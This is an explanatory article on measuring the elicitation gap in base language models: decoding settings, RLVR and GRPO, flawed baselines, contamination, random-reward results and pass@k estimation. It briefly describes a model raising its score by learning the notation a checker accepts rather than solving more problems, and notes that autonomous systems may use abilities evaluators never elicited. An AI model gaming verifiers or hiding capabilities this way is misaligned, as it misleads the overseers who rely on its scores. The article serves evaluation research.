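# Measuring the gap between a base model's typical outputs and the capability that can be elicited from it

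## What the gap is and what is needed to measure it

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. During this training, called pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it gives high probability to each next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Chat assistants and reasoning models start as base models and then go through further training.

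A base model's usual answer to a question is often a poor guide to what it can do. The same model may get the answer right with a few worked examples in the prompt, on the thirtieth attempt, or after a little extra training. Elicitation means using prompts, sampling methods and light training to bring out a skill the model already has. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's usual score and the best score it reaches with these methods. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) associates the term with Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), three organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities.

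### How a base model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them in two ways. Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one; a value below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p and discards the rest.

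Together, temperature and top-p can make some outputs impossible to sample. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Suppose three tokens are possible at some step, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The temperature changes these to about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The first two now add up to 0.96, so top-p drops the third and rescales the others to 0.76 and 0.24. The third token, which originally had a one-in-ten chance, can no longer appear at that step, however many samples the experimenter draws.

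The main reason to expect a gap is that training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not that text is a good answer. Some documents are written by textbook authors, others by people who guess, misremember, joke or copy somebody else's mistake. To predict them all well, a model must assign some probability to careless continuations. If seven in ten texts of a certain kind answer a question correctly, the best prediction puts 0.7 on the right answer and spreads 0.3 over the usual errors, even where the model could tell them apart. Its average answer therefore reflects the mixture of people who might have written the next line, rather than the best answer it could give. The model may also follow a question with another question, as many web pages do. Yue and colleagues saw something similar. Without examples in the prompt, their base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical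 responses, yet with enough sampling the same models solved complex problems.

### Training that changes what the model writes

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. A low-rank adapter uses fewer resources because the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the almost 17 million in the full matrix. The number 8 is the adapter's rank, and lowering it further restricts how much the training can change.

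Fine-tuning of this sort needs example answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing the last line of a solution with the known result or by running code against unit tests. In the notation of Yue and colleagues, the verifier returns a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the average of r over the training problems.

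Most of the RLVR models in that study came from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which works as follows.

1. Sample a group of answers to one problem from the current model, say eight.
2. Score each answer with the verifier.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (Implementations commonly divide by the group's standard deviation as well.)
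4. Update the parameters so that the tokens of above-average answers become more probable and those of below-average answers less so, with a limit on how far one update can go.
5. Repeat with new problems and fresh samples from the updated model.

The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to estimate how well an answer should score, whereas GRPO uses the group's average score. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, every score equals the average, so the correctness reward gives no direction for the update. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight contains a correct answer only about 8% of the time.

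### Default performance, gap and share recovered

Default performance is the model's average single-sample score on a task, under a stated plain prompt and decoding setting. For N problems, it is the mean of p₁, …, p_N, where pᵢ is the probability that one sample solves problem i. Yue and colleagues point out that such averages describe average-case behaviour and may not reveal that the model would solve a problem with more attempts.

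The other two quantities compare this score with something better:

elicitation gap = best score reached within a stated elicitation budget − default performance

share of the gap recovered = (score of the method − score of the base model) / (score of the reference model − score of the base model)

The reference model is usually a version of the same base model after full fine-tuning or RLVR. For example, a base model might score 20% on a set of problems with the plain prompt, 32% with five worked examples in the prompt, and 41% with a small adapter trained on 100 solutions, while an RLVR version scores 55%. The elicitation gap is 12 percentage points if the experimenter allows only prompting, and 21 if they also allow 100 training examples. The adapter recovers 21 of the 35 points between the base model and the RLVR model, or 60%. This share depends heavily on which reference model the experimenter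 picks, whereas the gap can be measured without one. The share is also unstable when the base and reference models score nearly the same, because a small error in the difference between their scores then changes it a lot.

Real measurements are less clean. In a study of post-training enhancements, METR (2024) tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that required a model to act as an agent, such as fixing a server or building a small website. The base model succeeded on 5% of them, give or take 2 points. The version that OpenAI had trained further by June 2023 reached 30% in the same simple agent program. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a trained scorer that chose among eight candidate actions at each step, which raised the success rate to 38%. Taken at face value, the best result is 33 points above the base model's, and OpenAI's training accounts for 25 of those points,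 or 76%.

The last two scores are each uncertain by 6 points either way, and the difference between them was not statistically significant, so the true share could be close to 100%. The 5% was measured with a demonstration of agent behaviour already in the prompt, so it is not a plain default. METR says that it spent only a day or two on prompting the base model and that more work would probably shrink the gap. Most importantly, OpenAI's training was extensive, so some of the 25 points may be skill that the training added, and a difference in scores cannot separate that from skill the base model already had.

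### A number that depends on the budget

An elicitation gap has a definite value only for a specified budget, which covers the number of samples drawn, the number of training examples and trainable parameters, and the computation used for sampling and training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* shows how much the result can depend on the number of trainable parameters alone. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between pre-trained and fully fine-tuned models, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

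Using more computation to answer has a similar effect, at least in finished products. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, tested recent commercial models with far larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. Each attempt could use 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, where 64,000 is typical, and 10 million on the FrontierMath problems, where 1 million is typical. Scores on both kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test at one small budget can understate progress between generations as well as the level of any one model.

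The study also shows that a token count does not fully describe a budget. In one condition, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct and could try again; in the other, they received only an acknowledgement. The feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. A user without an answer key could not provide this feedback, so scores obtained with it should be treated as having a different budget.

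### Why a measured capability is a lower bound

A model that solves a task under some setup can do the task, but a failure may be due to the setup. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. Their main example is a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When another team put the same model in a better agent program, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. *The Elicitation Game* also notes that researchers have elicited latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release.

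Running more trials with the same setup does not remove the difficulty. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a statistical test of whether its success rate is below a threshold, and they find that several widely cited negative results used too few trials. To conclude with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 independent trials without a success. But that conclusion applies only to the prompt, tools and decoding used in those trials. A different prompt has its own success rate, and the 299 failures provide little evidence about it.

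The lower bound holds only if the evaluator measures the best score without bias. *The Capability Frontier*, a 2026 study of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, warns that taking the best result across models or runs overstates performance, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck. If ten prompts each give a correct answer with probability 0.3, and each is tried on 100 problems, the best of the ten will score around 37% on average, though no prompt is better than any other. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the method on one set of problems and reporting its score on another, as METR (2024) asks in its elicitation guidelines.

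The same guidelines depart from a strict lower bound by letting evaluators count some failed runs as successes. METR distinguishes failures that reflect a real limit, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, from spurious ones, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little fine-tuning would remove. Evaluators may fix a spurious failure and run the task again, or count the run as a success. The second option estimates what the model would do after more work rather than what it has done, which is useful for safety. METR calls its recommendations reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

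### Who needs the number

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need to measure this gap because the model they test is rarely the one a determined user will have. Someone who obtains the parameters can fine-tune them, and even users without that access can try many prompts and tools. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. These evaluators therefore need to find the limit of a model's performance rather than its average score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that large samples of tasks measure average performance, while finding the limit requires enough resources on each task to get around incidental failures.

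The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) commits the companies that sign it to using elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, such as fine-tuning, and to matching the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk. Under this standard, the elicitation budget depends on the adversary, so the same model has a different gap for a hobbyist with an adapter than for a state laboratory. Barnett and Thiergart accept that misuse testing can work this way in principle, because only the capabilities that humans can elicit matter there, but they doubt that current evaluators are better at elicitation than capable attackers. They consider autonomous systems harder to test, because such a system might use abilities that no evaluator had managed to elicit.

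OpenAI tried this approach on its gpt-oss model before releasing the parameters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges. The resulting model still fell short of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The experiment is far more informative than a test of gpt-oss as shipped, but it still gives only a lower bound on the capability that can be elicited, since an outsider with better training tasks might get further.

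Researchers who study training also need the number to distinguish latent skills from absent ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) observes that the two can look identical when a model answers without examples or extra training. But a latent skill may take very little data and computation to bring out, while an absent one has to be learned from the training itself. This difference is central to two disputes. One is over the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training. The other is over whether RLVR adds capability to a base model or only makes its rare correct answers common.

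## Setting the baseline: prompts, templates and benchmarks seen in training

An elicitation gap is measured from default performance, so a badly measured default can create a gap or hide one. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, shows how large the error can be. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, alongside the instruct model, which Alibaba had trained further to follow instructions. With the official chat template around each problem, the base model scored 40.0% and the instruct model 72.2%. Without the template, they scored 67.6% and 72.8%. The further training therefore appears to add 32 points with the template and 5 without it.

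An evaluator can catch most errors of this kind by checking seven things in order: prompt format, chat template, few-shot examples, decoding, output limit, answer extraction and contamination.

### Prompt format and chat template

A chat template is a fixed wrapper of text and special markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Instruct models see it throughout their later training. A base model may never have seen it, so adding the template to a familiar kind of problem can produce a kind of document the model didn't encounter in training.

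*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompts on two Qwen2.5-Math models, which are base models with extra mathematical pre-training. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. All scores are for MATH-500 with greedy decoding.

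| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 61.8% | 69.0% |
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| R1 template | 21.2% | 0.0% |

A researcher who used the R1 template as the baseline could report a 69-point gain for any method that only got the 7B model to ignore the template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pre-trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a question with no template the most natural prompt.

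The bare question is a poor default prompt for base models other than Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, while Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with the R1 template. Wu and colleagues found that Llama3.1-8B scored only 1.6% on MATH-500 when given the problem alone, which probably reflects the prompt more than the model's mathematical ability. No single format is neutral across model families, so an evaluator has to try several and report the results for each.

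### Worked examples, decoding and output length

Worked examples in the prompt show a base model the task and the expected form of the answer, and they require no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in a 2025 post that any method said to improve reasoning should at least beat this baseline. They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower starting scores than Alibaba's releases or standardised evaluations had reported for the same models. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting model. Some of their comparisons are between a zero-shot result and a few-shot one, which they admit is not fully fair. As the table shows, worked examples are not always the best prompt.

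On MATH-500, the choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters little. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a template scored 72.2% with greedy decoding and averaged 68.5% over 16 samples. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, the same model solved five (16.7%) with greedy decoding but averaged about two (6.9%) over 16 samples.

Scores vary between runs partly because the benchmarks are small. If a model has a 0.3 chance of solving each of 30 problems, the standard deviation of its score in one run is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or 8.4 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 2.6. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found variation of about this size in nine fine-tuned reasoning models. Changing only the random seed gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, changing the temperature moved scores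 by up to 15%, and running one model on different computers moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8%. They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks and tuning the temperature for each model separately. When they re-evaluated several models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, the gains on AIME 2024 were within the starting model's own variation.

The output limit also needs to match. A grading program will normally mark a solution wrong if it is cut off before its last line, even if the reasoning was sound. Liu and colleagues allowed 3,000 tokens per answer, Wu and colleagues 4,096, and Hochlehnert and colleagues 32,768. If training makes solutions shorter, accuracy under a tight limit will rise because fewer solutions are cut off. Testing the starting model with a looser limit would show whether training also improved the mathematics.

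### Answer extraction

Before a verifier can compare an answer with the reference, it has to find that answer in the response. Base models make this difficult because they may never mark a final answer, or may invent another problem after solving the first. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the extraction step alone can move scores on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 is drawn, by up to 10 points. One rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. In another audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently.

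When a model learns to write answers in the notation a checker accepts, its higher score can look exactly like an improvement in problem solving. If a model solves 60% of problems and the checker rejects a tenth of its correct answers for their notation, the reported score is 54%. Training against the same checker rewards the accepted notation, so the score can rise to 60% without the model solving any new problems. The simplest way to detect this is to read a sample of the rejected answers by hand before training.

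### Benchmarks the model has already read

Contamination means that test problems, often with their solutions, were in the pre-training data. It raises default performance and can make a model appear to have a skill when it has only memorized particular answers. Wu and colleagues tested for it by giving each model the first part of a problem and checking whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. When given the first 40%, the rates were 39.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.6% for Llama3.1-8B.

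Newer problems serve as a control. Given the first 60% of each problem in the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, neither model completed any. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none from AIME 2025. Longer openings are less informative because the last words of a problem are often predictable. Given the first 80% of each problem, even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer: 53.6% of the time for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Llama solved only 1.6% in the same set-up even when it had the whole problem. The word-for-word measure is a fairer comparison because base models are best at continuing text.

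The evaluator should run the test on the base model without a chat template, because a template or further training can hide contamination. Applying the chat template lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer rate on the truncated problems from 53.6% to 20.2%. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, but Qwen3-8B, which had further training, completed 5.8%.

Memorisation does not account for all of the template effect. On LiveMathBench, where Wu and colleagues found no sign of memorisation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 9.5% without the template and 5.8% with it. Both scores are low, but accuracy was still more than a third lower with the template.

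### Random rewards that raised scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a surprising result that depends on these settings. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether the answers were correct, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Such rewards often produced no gain in Llama3 or OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In a replication, Wu and colleagues found that they had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it, and brought only marginal gains for the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already handled the template well.

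Much of the base model's rise looks like a return to the score it had without the template. In a rough calculation that combines figures from two papers, random rewards would raise the model from the 50.6% that Wu and colleagues measured with the template to 72.0%, and true rewards would raise it to 79.7%. The untrained model reached 72.2% on the bare problem. Random rewards therefore recover 74% of the gain from true rewards when the templated score is the baseline, but none of it when the bare-problem score is. True rewards still add about 7.5 points to the bare-problem score.

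*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's team, reports a similar effect without any training. When the team put meaningless placeholder text around each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than with Qwen's default prompt. Adding a sentence that proposed solving the problem in Python raised the score by 15.0 points. The score with the default prompt evidently understated what the model could do.

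A better baseline removes most of the apparent gain, but it doesn't explain why a random signal moves the model towards its best behaviour. Researchers have offered three main explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on each update. The algorithm divides a token's new probability by its old one and, in a common setting, stops rewarding further movement once this ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on the ratio cancel on average inside the range. Outside it, only pushes back toward the range still count.

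Wu and colleagues describe how this affects different tokens. A token with probability 0.5 can leave the range at 0.4 or at 0.6, and in either case the remaining pushes move it back. A token with probability 0.85 can't leave at the top, because its probability would have to reach 1.02, so it is only ever corrected upward. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely. This could reinforce a habit that Shao and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-Math models, which often write Python code as part of their reasoning without running it. Spurious rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%. The gain from the Python prompt fits this account.

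Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive bounds on the size of the clipping correction and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping makes the outputs less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy.

**Memorised problems.** Wu and colleagues accept the clipping mechanism but think that what it amplifies is stored answers. To test this they generated arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps that no model could have seen. Since the answers had long decimals and exact matches were rare, they replaced the right-or-wrong reward with

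r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b the correct one and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 99.5 to a problem whose solution is 100 earns about 0.75. On problems of 5 and 10 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues take this to rule out mathematical strength as the cause. That conclusion seems too strong, because the new problems were harder for the model as well as unseen, and its accuracy fell as the number of steps grew.

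Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect rewards and tracked perplexity, which falls as a model gives a text higher probability. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full text rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. By adjusting the strength of certain neurons in the middle layers, they could also increase or reduce the gain on contaminated problems. This is good evidence that the training made stored answers easier to retrieve, though part of the analysis assumes its conclusion, because it treats every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked. On LiveMathBench, correct, incorrect and random rewards all produced a small gain on the same questions, which they attribute to better formatting.

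Chen and colleagues explain the gains from random rewards by how often the model is already right. A coin toss can wrongly reward only one of eight sampled answers if the other seven are correct, but it can wrongly reward seven if only one is correct. Random rewards should therefore do less damage to strong models. They report gains in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math, a pattern that contamination in Qwen cannot explain.

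Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that ran the partial-prompt test, make a related case in *Mirage or Method?* based on model-task alignment, their term for how well a model's existing abilities fit a task. They measure it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic with several kinds of reward. Neither model could complete truncated problems from the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a logic benchmark, but both had high pass@k there. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on that part from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. On cipher puzzles, where pass@k was low, random rewards slightly lowered both models' scores, while correct rewards raised Qwen's from 4.8% to 20.4%.

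These results show that contamination is not necessary for a gain, but some of the gain may still come from the prompt. A reward for correct formatting alone raised Llama's Operation score by 8.4 points, almost as much as the 8.8 from random rewards. Formatting explains less of Qwen's gain, since the format reward added 10 points and random rewards added 26.4. On MATH-500, *Mirage or Method?* reports that training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 40.8% to 57.5%. In tests by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, the untrained model scored 67.6% when given the bare problem.

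### What later experiments changed

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. The last stage of training, called mid-training, uses a smaller collection of high-quality and task-focused text. The researchers took checkpoints from before and during this stage and trained them on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so leaked test items could not explain the results.

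Random rewards can raise scores on clean problems, but not reliably. At the end of ordinary pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and training with random rewards added 4.3. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the starting score was 13.5% and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, mostly because of four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

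A further experiment suggests that model strength is not the full explanation. Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so the number of wrongly rewarded answers was the same for each. The mid-training checkpoint still gained more. It gained 4.5 points versus 0.6 when both trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers, and 13.7 versus 2.9 when both trained on the mid-training checkpoint's answers. Some property of the model besides the accuracy of the sampled answers must matter.

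Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction, no run went above 23%. The best of 32 noisy runs overstates the typical result, but the contrast suggests that training without real problems can still improve how a model responds to a request for a worked solution. They acknowledge that the mechanism may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of decoding answers the model could already produce.

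Some researchers dispute that random rewards help reasoning. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell et al. (2025) attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations, and found in their own experiments that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes hurt performance. Gupta and Joshi still treat the cause of the gains as an open question. The strongest evidence is that the choice of prompt explains much of the original gain on MATH-500 and that Qwen models had memorised many of its problems. Neither finding explains the OLMo results, and no account yet predicts which checkpoint will respond to random rewards. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains on Qwen models can occur without real improvement in capability.

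The OLMo experiments also show that a correctly measured baseline can be a poor predictor of what training can reach. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards.

### A checklist for the baseline

1. **Report two starting scores.** Give the base model's score with the exact prompt used in training, and its score with the best of several free prompts: the problem alone, the official template and a few worked examples. Choose that prompt on separate problems, and measure the gain from the higher score. Keep the decoding, output limit and answer checker the same before and after training, and average at least ten runs on a benchmark of 30 or 40 problems.
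2. **Add a clean benchmark.** Use problems written after the model's release or generated for the test, at a difficulty where the base model solves some but not most. Run the partial-prompt test on the older benchmarks.
3. **Repeat the experiment on another model family.** A second Qwen model is a weak check, because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 show the same signs of contamination. Llama and OLMo have different pre-training data and respond differently to templates, so a result that holds for them too is less likely to come from one developer's choices.
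4. **Include a random-reward run, with several seeds.** If it gains nearly as much as the run with correct rewards, the information in those rewards did little of the work.

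## Drawing many samples: how pass@k is estimated and read

With the prompt and decoding settings fixed, the simplest way to get more out of a base model is to draw more samples. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, measures how much this helps. At k = 1, its average over the problems equals default performance. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) presented the usual way of estimating pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's paper on Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code. They tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, and counted a program as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

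### The estimator and a worked example

If one sample solves problem i with probability pᵢ, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^k. Therefore

pass@k = the average over problems of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

The evaluator does not know pᵢ. One option is to draw k samples for each problem and record 1 if any of them is correct and 0 otherwise, but the result varies a lot between runs. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Their estimate for one problem is

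pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures. If fewer than k samples failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

This estimate is correct on average. Each group of k samples has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. The fraction is an average over all such groups, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. The groups overlap, but that does not change the expected value.

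Suppose that 2 of 256 samples are correct and the evaluator wants pass@64. Most of the factors cancel:

C(254, 64) / C(256, 64) = (192 × 191) / (256 × 255) = 0.562

The estimate of pass@64 is therefore 1 − 0.562 = 0.438.

Chen and colleagues show that a shorter plug-in formula, which estimates p as c/n, is biased low. Here it gives 1 − (1 − 2/256)^64 = 0.395. The formula amounts to drawing the 64 samples with replacement, so the same failure can turn up more than once in a group.

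For example, if a problem's true success rate is exactly 2 in 256, its true pass@64 is 0.395. One batch of 256 samples might contain no correct answers, another two, and another four. Over many batches, the unbiased estimates average 0.395, but the plug-in estimates average 0.359. The plug-in average is too low because pass@64 rises steeply at small success rates and then flattens, so a batch with too few successes lowers the estimate by more than a batch with too many raises it. This bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem to improve on the plug-in estimate just because someone drew more samples. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

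Both formulas assume that the n samples are independent draws from the model for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a study of coding agents, criticises evaluators who use the number of test cases as n. A program that passes nine of its ten tests is one failed attempt at the problem, but entering n = 10 and c = 9 in the formula would give it a pass@2 of 1.

### How noisy the estimate is

For a single problem, the estimate is still rough. If the true success rate is 2 in 256, a batch of 256 samples contains no correct answers 13% of the time, and the estimate of pass@64 is then 0. One correct answer gives 0.25, two give 0.44 and three give 0.58. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.22, less than half the 0.49 that the evaluator would get by drawing only 64 samples and recording 1 if any were correct and 0 otherwise. Averaging over 30 problems of this kind reduces the sampling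 error to about 0.04. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes from a worst-case calculation that n should be at least two to four times k.

Many published curves exceed that limit at their largest k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) draws 256 samples per problem and reports pass@k at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. It gives the whole curve because training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. But when k equals n, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise, so the average is coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. On a benchmark of 30 problems, one lucky sample on an otherwise unsolved problem raises coverage by 3.3 points.

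The usual error bars can also fail on small benchmarks. If a model solves all 30 problems, the textbook formula √(p(1 − p)/30) gives an error of zero, which is clearly wrong. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) cites work by Bowyer et al. showing that such intervals are unreliable when there are few problems. It also describes a Bayesian alternative, which treats the success probability as unknown and narrows the range of plausible values as samples come in. This range is narrower for a problem the model has failed 10,000 times than for one it has failed 10 times, although both have a score of zero.

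### Why the average keeps rising

Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems that Codex solved in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. These probabilities determine pass@k for each problem.

| Success rate of one sample | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
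| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Ten samples are more than enough for the first problem and nearly enough for the second, so most of the increase in pass@k after that comes from the third. A real benchmark also has problems that a model solves once in a thousand or ten thousand attempts, so as k grows, the model is nearly always just starting to solve another group of problems.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic large-scale study of this in *Large Language Monkeys*, although AlphaCode had already drawn up to a million samples per programming problem. They drew 10,000 samples per problem on two sets of mathematical word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contest problems. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix real software bugs, they made 250 attempts per problem. Coverage rose on all five. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9%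 of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best published single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, which left two problems unsolved.

Base models improved too. Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the contest problems, and Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Each sample from a smaller model takes less computation, so models compared at the same k use different amounts of it. For a fixed amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered more of both word-problem sets and the formal proofs than the 70-billion-parameter one, but the larger model almost always did better on the contest problems.

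For many models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could describe the curve with a simple formula:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

with positive constants a and b. Once the model solves most problems, −log(pass@k) is close to the share still unsolved. The formula is a power law: if b is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly on the formal proofs.

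Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is odd, because on a problem with success rate p, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster than a power law. They confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems in Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models, so the power law had to come from differences in success rate between problems.

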